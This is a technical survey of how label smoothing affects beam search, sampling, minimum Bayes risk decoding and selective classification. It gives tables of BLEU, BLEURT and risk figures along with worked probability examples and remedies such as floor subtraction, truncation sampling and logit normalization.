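| Model | Czech | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 24.2, 23.4 | 40.3, 38.2 | 38.9, 35.5 | 28.6, 24.8 |
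| Smoothed, no correction | 24.5, 23.4 | 40.0, 37.2 | 39.1, 35.6 | 29.5, 23.7 |
| Smoothed, δ = 0.1/V | 24.6, 23.6 | 40.0, 38.0 | 39.1, 36.5 | 29.5, 24.0 |
| Smoothed, δ = 0.5/V | 24.5, 23.6 | 40.2, 38.5 | 39.2, 36.7 | 29.5, 24.4 |
| Smoothed, δ = 1/V | 24.5, 23.7 | 40.2, 38.5 | 39.2, 36.6 | 29.5, 24.6 |
| Smoothed, δ = 10/V | 24.5, 24.0 | 40.3, 39.0 | 39.2, 36.1 | 29.5, 25.7 |
| Smoothed, δ = 100/V | 24.3, 24.1 | 40.2, 39.3 | 39.2, 36.6 | 29.4, 26.5 |

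With the narrow beam, the correction raised the score by at most 0.3 points, for German, and did not raise it for Chinese. With the wide beam, the theoretical value, 0.1/V, raised scores by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and larger values raised them by up to 2.8. But no wide-beam score reached the best narrow-beam score for the same language.

Liang and colleagues conclude that subtracting more than the floor also offsets errors that smoothing does not cause. One such error may be the excess probability of EOS. The smoothed English-to-German model of Shi and colleagues gave EOS a probability of about 0.00006 at the first position. Subtracting a floor of 0.000003 would hardly change that, but subtracting 10/V, about 0.0003, would remove it. The two groups trained different models, so this is only a plausible explanation.

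Smoothing made the loss from widening the beam larger in all four languages. The loss ranged from 0.8 to 3.8 points without smoothing and from 1.1 to 5.8 with it. Smoothing added 2.0 points to the loss for Chinese but only 0.1 for French, so most of the loss had other causes.

Hard targets gave mixed results. With the narrow beam, they scored better only for German. With the wide beam, they were about a point ahead for German and Chinese, level for Czech and slightly behind for French. For German with the wide beam, the unsmoothed model was better on long sentences and worse on short ones, and its translations were longer, as a penalty that grows with length would be expected to produce. Liang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the small differences between smoothed and unsmoothed models could be chance. The effect of the correction is more certain, because the same trained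 model was tested with and without it.

Other experiments gave conflicting results on how smoothing affects decoding with wide beams. Riley and Chiang also decoded without adjusting for length, but found that smoothing did not shorten translations. Wang, Tu and colleagues found that their smoothed model lost no quality with a wide beam, but they do not mention whether their decoder adjusted for length. Such an adjustment would have hidden the penalty.

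Smoothing may also help beam search by reducing overconfidence. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, explain why accurate token probabilities matter even when the model ranks the tokens correctly. In their example, the correct output is "That's awesome". The true probabilities of the first token are 0.7 for "That's" and 0.3 for "It's", but the model gives 0.6 and 0.4. The next token is "awesome" with probability 0.6 after "That's", or "ok" with probability 0.91 after "It's". The model therefore scores "It's ok" at 0.364 and "That's awesome" at 0.360. With the true probabilities for the first token, the scores would be 0.273 and 0.420. Greedy decoding finds the correct output in both cases, but beam search with a beam size of 2 finds it only with the true probabilities.

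Whether smoothing helps or harms search with a wide beam may therefore depend on how overconfident the model would be without it. Wang, Tu and colleagues' unsmoothed model was overconfident in over half the tokens it generated, so smoothing had a large error to reduce.

Kumar and Sarawagi also tested five older recurrent models and a public Transformer trained with label smoothing. The Transformer was slightly underconfident, and its BLEU score fell by 1.2 points when the beam size rose from 4 to 12. They fitted a correction that uses a different temperature for each token and adjusts EOS separately. The correction reduced the fall to 0.4 points, but they measured this on development data partly used for the fitting.

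### Calibrated tokens, underconfident sequences

Undoing label smoothing might bring back the overconfidence that smoothing is meant to prevent. Liang and colleagues checked for this using Ott and colleagues' set-level test, which compares the total probability of a model's 200 best outputs with how often those outputs include the human translation.

| Model | German, total probability | German, translation included | French, total probability | French, translation included |
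|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.097 | 13.6% | 0.098 | 9.4% |
| Smoothed | 0.031 | 13.6% | 0.025 | 9.5% |
| Smoothed, δ = 0.1/V | 0.067 | 13.6% | 0.067 | 9.4% |
| Smoothed, δ = 1/V | 0.096 | 13.6% | 0.094 | 9.5% |
| Smoothed, δ = 10/V | 0.121 | 13.4% | 0.118 | 9.3% |
| Smoothed, δ = 100/V | 0.179 | 13.3% | 0.181 | 9.4% |

The smoothed German model gave its 200 best outputs a total probability of 0.031, although they included the human translation 13.6% of the time. Without smoothing, the two figures were much closer for German and almost equal for French. The theoretical correction removed only part of the underconfidence, probably because many wrong tokens were above the floor and kept some probability. Calibration was best at δ = 10/V for German and 1/V for French. At 100/V, which gave the best wide-beam BLEU score for three of the four languages, both models were overconfident.

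This result and Müller and colleagues' finding that smoothing improved the calibration of a translation model's individual tokens can both be true, although Liang and colleagues say they contradict each other. Token-level calibration error averages the differences between confidence and accuracy, while the probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities. For example, suppose each token in a 20-token translation has a true probability of 0.95 and the model gives it 0.93. The calibration error is 0.02, but the translation's probability is 0.23 instead of 0.36. If the model gives each token 0.855, the full 10% reduction from smoothing, the translation's probability is 0.04.

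The set-level results roughly match what such compounding would produce. For German, smoothing reduced the total from 0.097 to 0.031, which is about the same as multiplying it by 0.9 eleven times. The reduction for French corresponds to thirteen times. Many sentences are longer than 11 or 13 tokens, but short sentences contribute most to the average because their best outputs have far more of the total probability.

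The unsmoothed models also differed. Müller and colleagues' model was overconfident on individual tokens, so smoothing could correct that. Liang and colleagues' models showed little or no overconfidence in the set-level test, so smoothing only made them underconfident.

Huang and colleagues tried to prevent the compounding during training. Their method, for recognizing speech and reading text in images, smooths a token only if the model often gets it wrong after the preceding token. All other tokens keep hard targets, so a long output of easy tokens incurs little or no penalty.

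### Dividing by length

Developers had a simpler remedy for short translations long before 2022. Length normalization ranks outputs by their average log probability per token instead of the total. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) describes it as the most widely used correction of its kind, because it has no parameter to tune. It also cancels the penalty from smoothing:

(1/n) [ln q(w₁ … wₙ | x) + n ln(1 − ε)] = (1/n) ln q(w₁ … wₙ | x) + ln(1 − ε)

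The last term is the same for every output, so it cannot change the ranking. The empty output also loses its advantage, because if EOS has the floor probability, the empty output's average is −12.7, far below the average of about −0.5 for an ordinary translation.

Liang and colleagues decoded without length normalization because they wanted to explain the bias, not just reduce it. They did not test whether their correction still helps when the decoder uses length normalization.

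One common alternative is a word reward, which adds a constant γ to the score for every token. A reward of γ = 0.105 would cancel the penalty from smoothing with ε = 0.1. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) uses another common method, dividing the score by ((5 + n)/6)^α, where a larger α favours longer outputs more. With α = 0.6, for example, the difference between the smoothing penalties on a 20-token and a 10-token output shrinks from 1.05 to 0.29. Together with a penalty for leaving source words untranslated, this formula raised Google's BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4.

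Murray and Chiang compared length normalization with a word reward. They tuned γ on a small dataset, raising it when the translations were too short on average and lowering it when they were too long. Each table cell gives the BLEU score with the narrow beam, then with the wide one.

| Direction | Beam sizes | No correction | Length normalization | Word reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English | 10, 1,000 | 24.9, 3.7 | 26.2, 25.3 | 26.5, 25.7 |
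| German to English | 10, 75 | 29.6, 28.2 | 30.7, 30.9 | 30.3, 30.6 |
| French to English | 10, 200 | 30.0, 19.4 | 30.7, 30.7 | 29.4, 29.8 |
| English to French | 10, 200 | 25.8, 24.3 | 25.4, 25.5 | 25.5, 25.5 |

Both methods removed nearly all of the loss from wide beams. For Russian, 37.3% of the uncorrected translations were empty at a beam size of 1,000. The tuned rewards ranged from 0.35 to 1.20 per token, roughly 3 to 11 times what would be needed to offset smoothing. Murray and Chiang's training settings do not include smoothing. This is further evidence that smoothing adds to a much larger existing bias.

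Length normalization has drawbacks too. It slightly lowered the narrow-beam score for English to French, and Kumar and Sarawagi found that it lowered the test scores of five of their six models. They call it "arguably a hack" because training does not use it. The normalized score is also not the probability of the output, whereas subtracting the floor still gives a probability distribution.

Normalization also does not solve every problem with wide beams. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) reports tests of beam search on three current language models, with outputs ranked by perplexity, which is equivalent to length normalization. Increasing the beam size from 1 to 4 made almost no difference for Qwen and lowered the results of Llama and Mistral by 5.4 and 3.9 points. The paper attributes this to noise in the scores used for ranking, since a search over more candidates is more likely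 to pick one that was rated too highly. Ranking the candidates with a separate model trained to judge them turned the losses into gains of 3.4 to 8.9 points.

Narrow beams are still common in translation. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) gives 3 to 5 as typical sizes. The correction by Liang and colleagues made little difference at a beam size of 4.

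## 2020 to 2023: drawing samples from a smoothed model

Label smoothing harms sampling much more than beam search. Beam search compares individual outputs, so smoothing harms it when one bad output, such as the empty translation, scores above the good ones. Sampling depends on the total probability of all bad outputs, however unlikely each one is, and smoothing makes that total large.

### The chance of a stray token

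At the smoothed optimum, (1 − ε)q + ε/V, each sampled token comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a uniform draw over the whole vocabulary with probability ε. A text of n tokens therefore contains at least one uniform draw with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ:

| ε | 7 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.8% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 0.1 | 52.2% | 87.8% | 99.5% |
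| 0.2 | 79.0% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

If ten of 32,000 tokens would fit, uniform sampling will pick one of them only once in 3,200 draws on average.

The uniform part rarely ends a text too early. With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it produces EOS with a probability of about 0.000003 per step, which would cut short about one in 6,400 outputs of 50 tokens. It far more often makes a text run on, because where a sentence should end, it puts another token in place of EOS in 10% of samples. Smoothing therefore tends to make samples too long, although it favours short outputs in beam search.

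Trained models only approximate this optimum. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (Graça, Kim and colleagues, 2019) found that smoothing moved about 7% of the probability in English-to-German models from the 100 most likely words to the rest of the vocabulary. The optimum for ε = 0.1 would move nearly 10%. If each token independently had a 7% risk of being unsuitable, about 40% of 7-token texts and 97% of 50-token texts would contain at least one unsuitable token.

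One stray token can also spoil the rest of the output. In an example from Graça and colleagues, the smoothed model correctly translated "it is seen as a long saga full of surprises" into German, but after the full stop it produced the English word "injury" instead of EOS, then a long string of unrelated words about showers, palaces and diesel. The model trained without smoothing translated the sentence correctly and stopped.

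Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, show the same effect in a count-based model that predicts each word from the previous four. When they mixed its probabilities with a uniform distribution, the generated text became nonsense after the first stray word. That word created a context the model had never seen, so the next word was drawn from the uniform distribution alone. Neural networks can generalize to unseen contexts and may recover, but they also have to continue from text unlike their training data.

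Graça and colleagues used samples for back-translation, in which a reverse model translates text from the target language into the source language to create extra training pairs. A model trained on pairs from the smoothed reverse model had a perplexity of 9.07 on its training data. Without smoothing, the perplexity was 5.17, almost the same as the 5.18 for pairs written by humans. But removing smoothing hardly improved the final translations. BLEU was unchanged on two test sets and rose by 0.3 points on a third. Keeping the smoothed reverse model but sampling only words with a probability of at least 10% raised BLEU by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

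### Choosing the sample most like the others

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* argues that translation systems should use the whole distribution instead of looking for its most probable output. Samples from its models, which were trained without label smoothing, were closer to human translations in length and word frequencies than beam search outputs were. But a single random sample was usually a worse translation than the beam search output. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, samples averaged 22.4 over six test sets, while beam search scored 28.6.

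The paper therefore turns to minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, an older method that draws many samples and returns the one most similar to the others on average. With samples y₁ … y_N and a similarity measure u, it picks the sample h with the highest value of

(1/N) Σᵢ u(yᵢ, h)

Suppose five samples consist of three good translations, an empty one and a nonsensical one. If the similarity is 0.6 between any two good translations, 1 between a sample and itself, and 0 otherwise, each good translation has an average similarity of 0.44 to the five samples, and each bad one 0.2. An empty translation can be the most probable single output and still not be chosen, because it resembles none of the other samples.

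With 30 samples, MBR averaged 28.8 METEOR points, about the same as beam search. It scored higher than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3), which had little training data, and lower for German (34.4 against 37.1). The paper reports results for smoothed models only with beam search, so it does not show how smoothing affects MBR.

*DC-MBR* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison for English-to-German Transformers. The table gives scores on BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, which was also the similarity measure in MBR. The last two columns use samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5, which "cools" the model.

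| ε | Beam search | MBR, 10 samples | MBR, 50 samples | Cooled MBR, 10 samples | Cooled MBR, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 | 52.1 | 67.9 | 69.4 |
| 0.2 | 64.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| 0.3 | 64.6 | 17.1 | 21.0 | 68.3 | 69.8 |

Label smoothing hardly changed the beam search scores but severely lowered those of ordinary MBR. Using BLEURT both to choose and to score translations favours MBR over beam search, but this bias cannot explain why MBR's scores fell so far as ε grew.

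Yan and colleagues explain the collapse with a 30-token translation in which every token is certain. At the optimum for ε = 0.1, the model gives this translation a probability of 0.9³⁰, or 4%. The chance that at least one sample contains no uniform draws is then 35% with ten samples and 89% with 50. With ε = 0.2, the chance is only 6% with 50 samples. MBR over whole texts can do no better than its best candidate, as *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out, so it fails when every sample is damaged.

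Another test by Yan and colleagues supports this explanation. MBR uses samples both as candidates and as the texts it compares candidates with, and the two sets can be drawn at different temperatures. For a model with ε = 0.1, drawing the candidates at a lower temperature raised the score by about 20 points. Choosing the best temperature for the comparison texts then added only about 1.5 points.

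The damage also occurs with other forms of entropy regularization. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned 45 models with the family of entropy penalties that Meister and colleagues had proposed. The higher a model's average entropy per token, the worse MBR performed, with a correlation of −0.99.

### What cooling does to the distribution

Lowering the sampling temperature greatly reduces the probability that label smoothing spreads evenly across the vocabulary. If only one continuation is possible and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the optimal gap between the correct token's logit and each wrong token's logit is 12.6 for ε = 0.1. Halving the temperature doubles the gap to 25.1 and cuts the total probability of the wrong tokens from 0.1 to 0.0000004.

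Yan and colleagues prove that when only one continuation is possible, lowering the temperature turns the optimal distribution for one ε into the optimal distribution for a smaller ε. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 in this example requires a temperature of 12.57/14.97, or 0.84. The formula printed in their paper omits the vocabulary size and would give 0.48.

When several continuations are possible, lowering the temperature does not undo smoothing. For tokens A, B and C with true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the smoothed model at a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. This removes the tail but makes A 12 times as likely as B, instead of 3.5 times. Subtracting the floor that smoothing adds to every token's probability, as Liang and colleagues did for beam search, would recover the true values.

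Sharper distributions can also help MBR for reasons unrelated to label smoothing, since cooling improved the unsmoothed model by 5.0 points with 10 samples and 1.4 with 50. The gain shrinks as the number of samples grows, and with 250 samples the unsmoothed model benefited only from milder cooling, at temperatures such as 0.6 or 0.8.

### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

To explain why it helps to truncate, that is, to discard unlikely tokens before each draw, Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model's output as a mixture:

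p = (1 − s)q + sr

Here q is the true distribution, r is a nearly uniform one, and s is the amount of smoothing. Truncation is then "desmoothing", or finding the tokens with nonzero probability under q and discarding those that only have probability because of r.

The formula has almost the same form as the optimum under label smoothing, but Hewitt and colleagues are describing models trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Such a model gives every word a little probability because the loss is very large when the word that actually comes next has a probability near zero. The developer sets ε in label smoothing, whereas s in Hewitt and colleagues' account is unknown and varies with the context. They present the mixture as an idealization and have not measured s directly.

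Other experiments confirm that unsmoothed models can have a heavy tail. In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023) trained translation models without label smoothing. At one position in an English-to-German example, all but five of the 32,000 tokens had a probability below 0.02, but together they had 21.4%. Some of these tokens may have been acceptable, so the 21.4% is not a measurement of s. Ott and colleagues studied an English-to-French model that was probably also unsmoothed, and its samples were much worse than its beam search outputs. When scored against the closest of ten human translations, 200 samples had an average BLEU score of 39.1, and 200 beam search outputs averaged 56.4.

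### Where to cut

At the optimum under label smoothing, every impossible token has probability ε/V and every possible one has more, so removing tokens below a threshold just above ε/V would undo nearly all of the damage. In the example with A, B and C, doing this and rescaling restores the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 almost exactly. In trained models, the probabilities of impossible tokens vary widely, so practical thresholds are much higher. Hewitt and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 0.001 for OpenAI's early GPT-2 language models, while Freitag and colleagues used 0.02 for translation. Hewitt and colleagues call this method epsilon sampling, where epsilon is the threshold rather than the smoothing parameter.

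Top-p (nucleus) sampling instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Label smoothing can fill this set with wrong tokens. If only one token is possible and ε = 0.1, that token has a probability of 0.9. With p = 0.95, the set must also include about 16,000 wrong tokens to make up the other 0.05. With p = 0.9 or less, it contains only the correct token.

Top-p sampling can also cut too many words when a model is very confident. GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so sampling with p = 0.95 allowed no other name. A fixed probability threshold avoids this, but it cuts too many words when thousands are possible, such as after "The" at the start of a text. Hewitt and colleagues therefore proposed eta sampling, which lowers the threshold when the distribution has high entropy.

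Eta sampling raised GPT-2's score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.589 to 0.880 for the smallest model and from 0.882 to 0.942 for the largest. Top-p sampling scored almost the same as eta sampling. When human raters compared the ends of long texts, they preferred eta sampling in 53% of cases and top-p in 40%.

Newer rules set the cut-off relative to the most likely token. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes one called min-p, which keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability. With a fraction of 0.05, the cut-off in the smoothed example would be about 0.03, so min-p would keep A, B and C and remove the whole tail.

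### Truncation with and without label smoothing

Truncation also improves MBR. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per sentence from their unsmoothed models and had professional translators mark errors in the chosen translations. For English to German, the average error score was 1.36 for beam search, 1.16 for MBR with plain sampling and 1.04 for MBR with a threshold of 0.02. The threshold gave the best result in all four translation directions. With the temperature raised to 2, MBR chose translations with the highest BLEURT score for English to German, but the translators gave them an error score of 1.26, worse than with plain sampling. By 2024, threshold sampling had become the leading way to generate samples for MBR, according to *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024).

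Developers who truncate the distribution when sampling may not need to give up label smoothing. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compares a small English-to-German model trained with and without it. Training without smoothing gave considerably better results when the candidates came from plain sampling, but worse results with top-p sampling at p = 0.6. Top-p sampling from the smoothed model also did better than plain sampling from the unsmoothed one. Such a low p removes most of the tail in either case, so the smoothed model may have kept the training benefits of smoothing. This is a single comparison on a small dataset.

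Human writers sometimes choose words to which a model assigns a low probability, and truncation can rule these words out. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures this with an exclusion rate, the share of words in human text that a given truncation rule would have excluded.

Many current language models may no longer need truncation to answer accurately. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compares plain sampling with six truncation settings on ten models. Truncation helped only models whose accuracy collapsed as the temperature rose. For models that stayed accurate, no truncation method improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, which suggests that leaving low-probability tokens in the distribution does little harm on these tasks.

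Label smoothing could make a model more sensitive to sampling temperature. With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model at the optimum of the smoothed loss would give the only correct token a probability of 0.90 at temperature 1, but only 0.33 at temperature 1.3.

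## 2022 to 2025: ranking right answers above wrong ones

A developer can have a model withhold an answer when its confidence is low, for example so that a doctor reads a medical scan instead. This only works if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Label smoothing often brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but studies from 2022 onwards found that it makes a classifier's errors harder to identify from its confidence.

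### Coverage and risk

In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of them wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 5%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidences are informative, also lowers risk.

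Risk at a given coverage depends only on the order of the confidences, not on their values. Suppose three classifiers each label 800 of 1,000 images correctly. Each gives one confidence to half of the images and a lower one to the other half:

| Classifier | Higher confidence (accuracy) | Lower confidence (accuracy) | ECE | Risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 (98%) | 0.62 (62%) | 0 | 2% |
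| B | 0.85 (85%) | 0.75 (75%) | 0 | 15% |
| C | 0.80 (98%) | 0.70 (62%) | 0.13 | 2% |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B makes 75 errors in its 500 most confident answers and A makes only 10. C is badly calibrated but does as well as A because it ranks the images in the same order.

Recalibrating a model therefore does little for selective classification. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that corrections which only rescale confidence rarely change how predictions are ranked. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling made error detection worse when they chose the temperature on validation data, and hardly improved it even with the best temperature for the test data.

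In theory, smoothing should not change the ranking either. If a model's top probability were the true probability q of being right, ranking by it would give the lowest possible risk at every coverage. The smoothed optimum replaces q with (1 − ε)q + ε/K, which still rises with q, so the order stays the same. Any harm must come from real networks departing from this optimum.

### More overlap between right and wrong predictions

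Zhu and colleagues trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were uninformative. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered this figure from 90.8% to 81.9% for a 110-layer ResNet and by 6 to 8 points for the other three networks. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the ResNet's figure fell from 85.0% to 82.9%.

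On CIFAR-10, label smoothing did most of its harm among the more confident predictions. A threshold that accepted 95% of the ResNet's correct predictions also accepted about 45% of its errors, with or without smoothing. The smoothed network must therefore have done worse at stricter thresholds, which a cautious user would choose.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to smoothing lowering the confidence of correct predictions, so that it overlaps more with the confidence of wrong ones. They do not think calibration and error detection have to conflict. Combining two training methods that favour weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss improved both. The ResNet's ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.005, and its ranking figure rose to 93.8%. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) likewise argues that suitable calibration methods can help detect errors in certain tasks. But a follow-up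 by Zhu's group, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), again reports that popular calibration methods did worse than plain training on ImageNet.

### Larger networks and unfamiliar images

Zhu and colleagues had tested only one value of ε, as part of a broader comparison. Xia and colleagues varied ε and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network, which labels every pixel in an image, on the Cityscapes street scenes. They left out mixup and similar methods, which blend pairs of training images and their labels, because these also soften the targets. They tested on 40,000 ImageNet photographs and on 5,000 pixels from each of 400 street scenes.

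Smoothing slightly lowered risk at high coverage, but as coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than the unsmoothed ones, especially with a larger ε. To keep risk on ImageNet within 1%, every smoothed network had to reject almost all the photographs. In one street scene, the networks trained with and without smoothing both labelled part of a sidewalk as road, but the smoothed one was far more confident in the mistake.

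Smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tables of customer data also favoured hard targets. The effect was weaker on the customer data, where Xia and colleagues warn that the curves are unreliable because there were few errors.

They then tested the ImageNet networks on the photographs mixed with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The networks had trained only on photographs, so they should fit the sketches less well. The table describes the 9,088 most confident predictions in each test (10% coverage).

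| Network | ε | Sketches accepted | Errors on accepted sketches | Errors on accepted photographs | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% | 168 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% | 470 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% | 774 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% | 905 |
| Vision Transformer | 0 | 559 | 6.3% | 1.1% | 125 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.1 | 859 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 260 |
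| Vision Transformer | 0.2 | 1,161 | 13.9% | 2.5% | 357 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.3 | 1,470 | 20.0% | 3.3% | 548 |

With the usual ε of 0.1, the ResNet made nearly three times as many errors in these predictions, and the Vision Transformer twice as many. Errors also rose on ordinary photographs, but much faster on sketches. Each row describes a single trained network, so the exact numbers would differ in another run. The upward trend is less doubtful, because errors increase with every step in ε for both networks.

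No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments yet. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites selective classification as a known problem for smoothing but does not retest it.

### Why the top logit falls less on likely errors

To explain the damage, Xia and colleagues applied their formula for the extra gradient from smoothing, ε(qₖ − 1/K), to the class that the network predicts. For that class, qₖ is the true probability that the prediction is right, or 1 − P(error), so the extra gradient on the top logit is

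ε(1 − P(error) − 1/K)

A descent step lowers the logit in proportion to this, so smoothing holds the top logit down less when the prediction is more likely to be wrong.

A network with 1,000 classes might be equally confident about two images even though its prediction has a 95% chance of being right for the first and 30% for the second. With ε = 0.1, the extra gradient is 0.095 for the first image and 0.030 for the second, so smoothing pushes the better prediction's top logit down about three times as hard. The worse prediction then tends to end up with the higher confidence. The difference is larger with a single hard label per image, where the extra gradient is ε(1 − 1/K) if the prediction matches the label and −ε/K if it does not.

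A network that fitted both images well would not have been equally confident about them. The argument therefore applies where the fit is uneven, which is consistent with the large effect on sketches.

Xia and colleagues also looked for this mechanism in test predictions. Among the smoothed ResNet-50's predictions at the same confidence, the wrong ones had higher top logits than the right ones. In the unsmoothed network, the two groups had similar top logits. This supports the explanation, although the gradient formula cannot predict the size of the damage. The formula compares two losses at the same weights, but two separately trained networks soon have different weights, and training on one image also changes the logits for other images.

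A negative ε would reverse the extra push, but it would also make the target for every wrong class negative, so the loss would fall without limit as a wrong class's probability approached zero. Xia and colleagues could not make training stable enough to test this option.

### Normalizing the logits after training

A smoothed network can recover much of what it lost without retraining. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, replace the top probability with a score computed from the logits. With z̄ for the average logit, the score is

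(maxₖ zₖ − z̄) / (Σₖ |zₖ − z̄|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here p is a number that the developer chooses using held-out images, not a probability. The predicted class stays the same, and only the order in which the model accepts predictions changes.

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes classifies two photographs, each with a confidence of 0.90. For the first, the top logit is 9.1 and all the others are 0, so the remaining probability is spread evenly over 999 classes, as in a smoothed target with ε = 0.1. For the second, the top logit is 12, one rival has 9.7 and the rest are 0, so nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the rival. The second prediction is more doubtful, but its softmax confidence is the same. Dividing the top logit by the p-norm of all the logits, with p = 5, gives a score of 1.00 for the first photograph and 0.94 for the second, so a rising threshold rejects the second one first.

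The example fits both explanations of why the method works. Cattelan and Silva point out that the method reduces the influence of the smallest logits, which can together receive too much probability. Xia and colleagues emphasize that, among predictions with equal confidence, those with a higher top logit get a lower score. In a smoothed network, a higher top logit at the same confidence is a sign of error, so the method ranks errors lower. In a network trained on hard targets, the top logit adds little information beyond the confidence, so the method helps little.

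Their experiments support this. Normalization brought the smoothed networks' performance in selective classification close to that of the unsmoothed networks, which it barely changed. A developer can therefore keep the small gain in accuracy from smoothing and still reject errors well. However, the repair is incomplete, since a large mislabelled area in one street scene kept a high confidence after normalization.

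Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, and their methods clearly improved 58 of them. The worst case was EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose risk stayed above 5% at every coverage when they ranked predictions by top probability. After normalization, it could answer 55.3% of the test images at 2% risk. VGG16, an older network, did not benefit. Choosing p required fewer than 500 labelled images.

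They suspected label smoothing and mixup, but did not test either separately. Xia and colleagues later found label smoothing in the public training code of EfficientNet-V2 and several other classifiers that had done poorly. Those training recipes also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments in which only ε changed.

### Penalizing the top logit instead of the correct one

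*MaxSup* changes the loss itself. It starts from the term that, as Peters and Martins also showed, smoothing adds to plain cross-entropy: ε(z(label) − z̄). This term splits into two sums, one over the classes with lower logits than the label and one over those with higher logits:

(ε/K) Σ (z(label) − zₖ) − (ε/K) Σ (zₖ − z(label))

The paper calls the first part regularization because it penalizes the label's lead over other classes. The second part is zero when the prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, the second part lowers the loss as the classes ahead of the label move further ahead. The paper calls this part error amplification.

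The proposed remedy, also named MaxSup, adds ε(maxₖ zₖ − z̄) to plain cross-entropy. This is identical to label smoothing when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, the penalty applies to the top-ranked wrong class instead of the label.

The word "amplification" can mislead, because it describes only one part of the loss. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives a wrong class a probability of 0.90 and the labelled class 0.05. With ε = 0.1, and treating the logits as free parameters, one descent step of size 1 has these effects:

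| Loss | Change in wrong logit | Change in label's logit | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | −0.90 | +0.95 | 1.85 |
| Label smoothing | −0.90 | +0.85 | 1.75 |
| MaxSup | −1.00 | +0.95 | 1.95 |

Label smoothing still lowers the wrong class's score and raises the correct class's, but it closes the gap between them about 5% more slowly than plain cross-entropy does. MaxSup closes it about 5% faster than cross-entropy.

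Nearly all of the slowdown also comes from the part called regularization. In this example, if only one class is ahead of the label, the regularization part covers 998 classes and the amplification part covers one. The paper's own ablation, in which it adds each part separately to plain cross-entropy, is consistent with this. It used DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet:

| Term added to plain cross-entropy | Accuracy |
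|---|---|
| None | 74.21% |
| Label smoothing | 75.91% |
| Regularization part only | 75.98% |
| Amplification part only | 73.63% |
| MaxSup | 76.12% |

Removing the amplification part from smoothing changed accuracy by only 0.07 points. Adding that part alone lowered accuracy by 0.58 points, but this overstates its effect in ordinary smoothing because the ablation divides the sum by the number of classes ranked above the label instead of by all K = 1,000 classes. When only one class ranks above the label, the part has 1,000 times its usual weight.

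The paper doesn't report run-to-run variation for the ablation. In its repeated runs of DeiT-Small, the standard deviations for these three methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 points. With that much variation, two single runs can easily differ by 0.2 points by chance. The 1.70-point gain from smoothing is therefore real, but the further 0.21 points from MaxSup could be noise.

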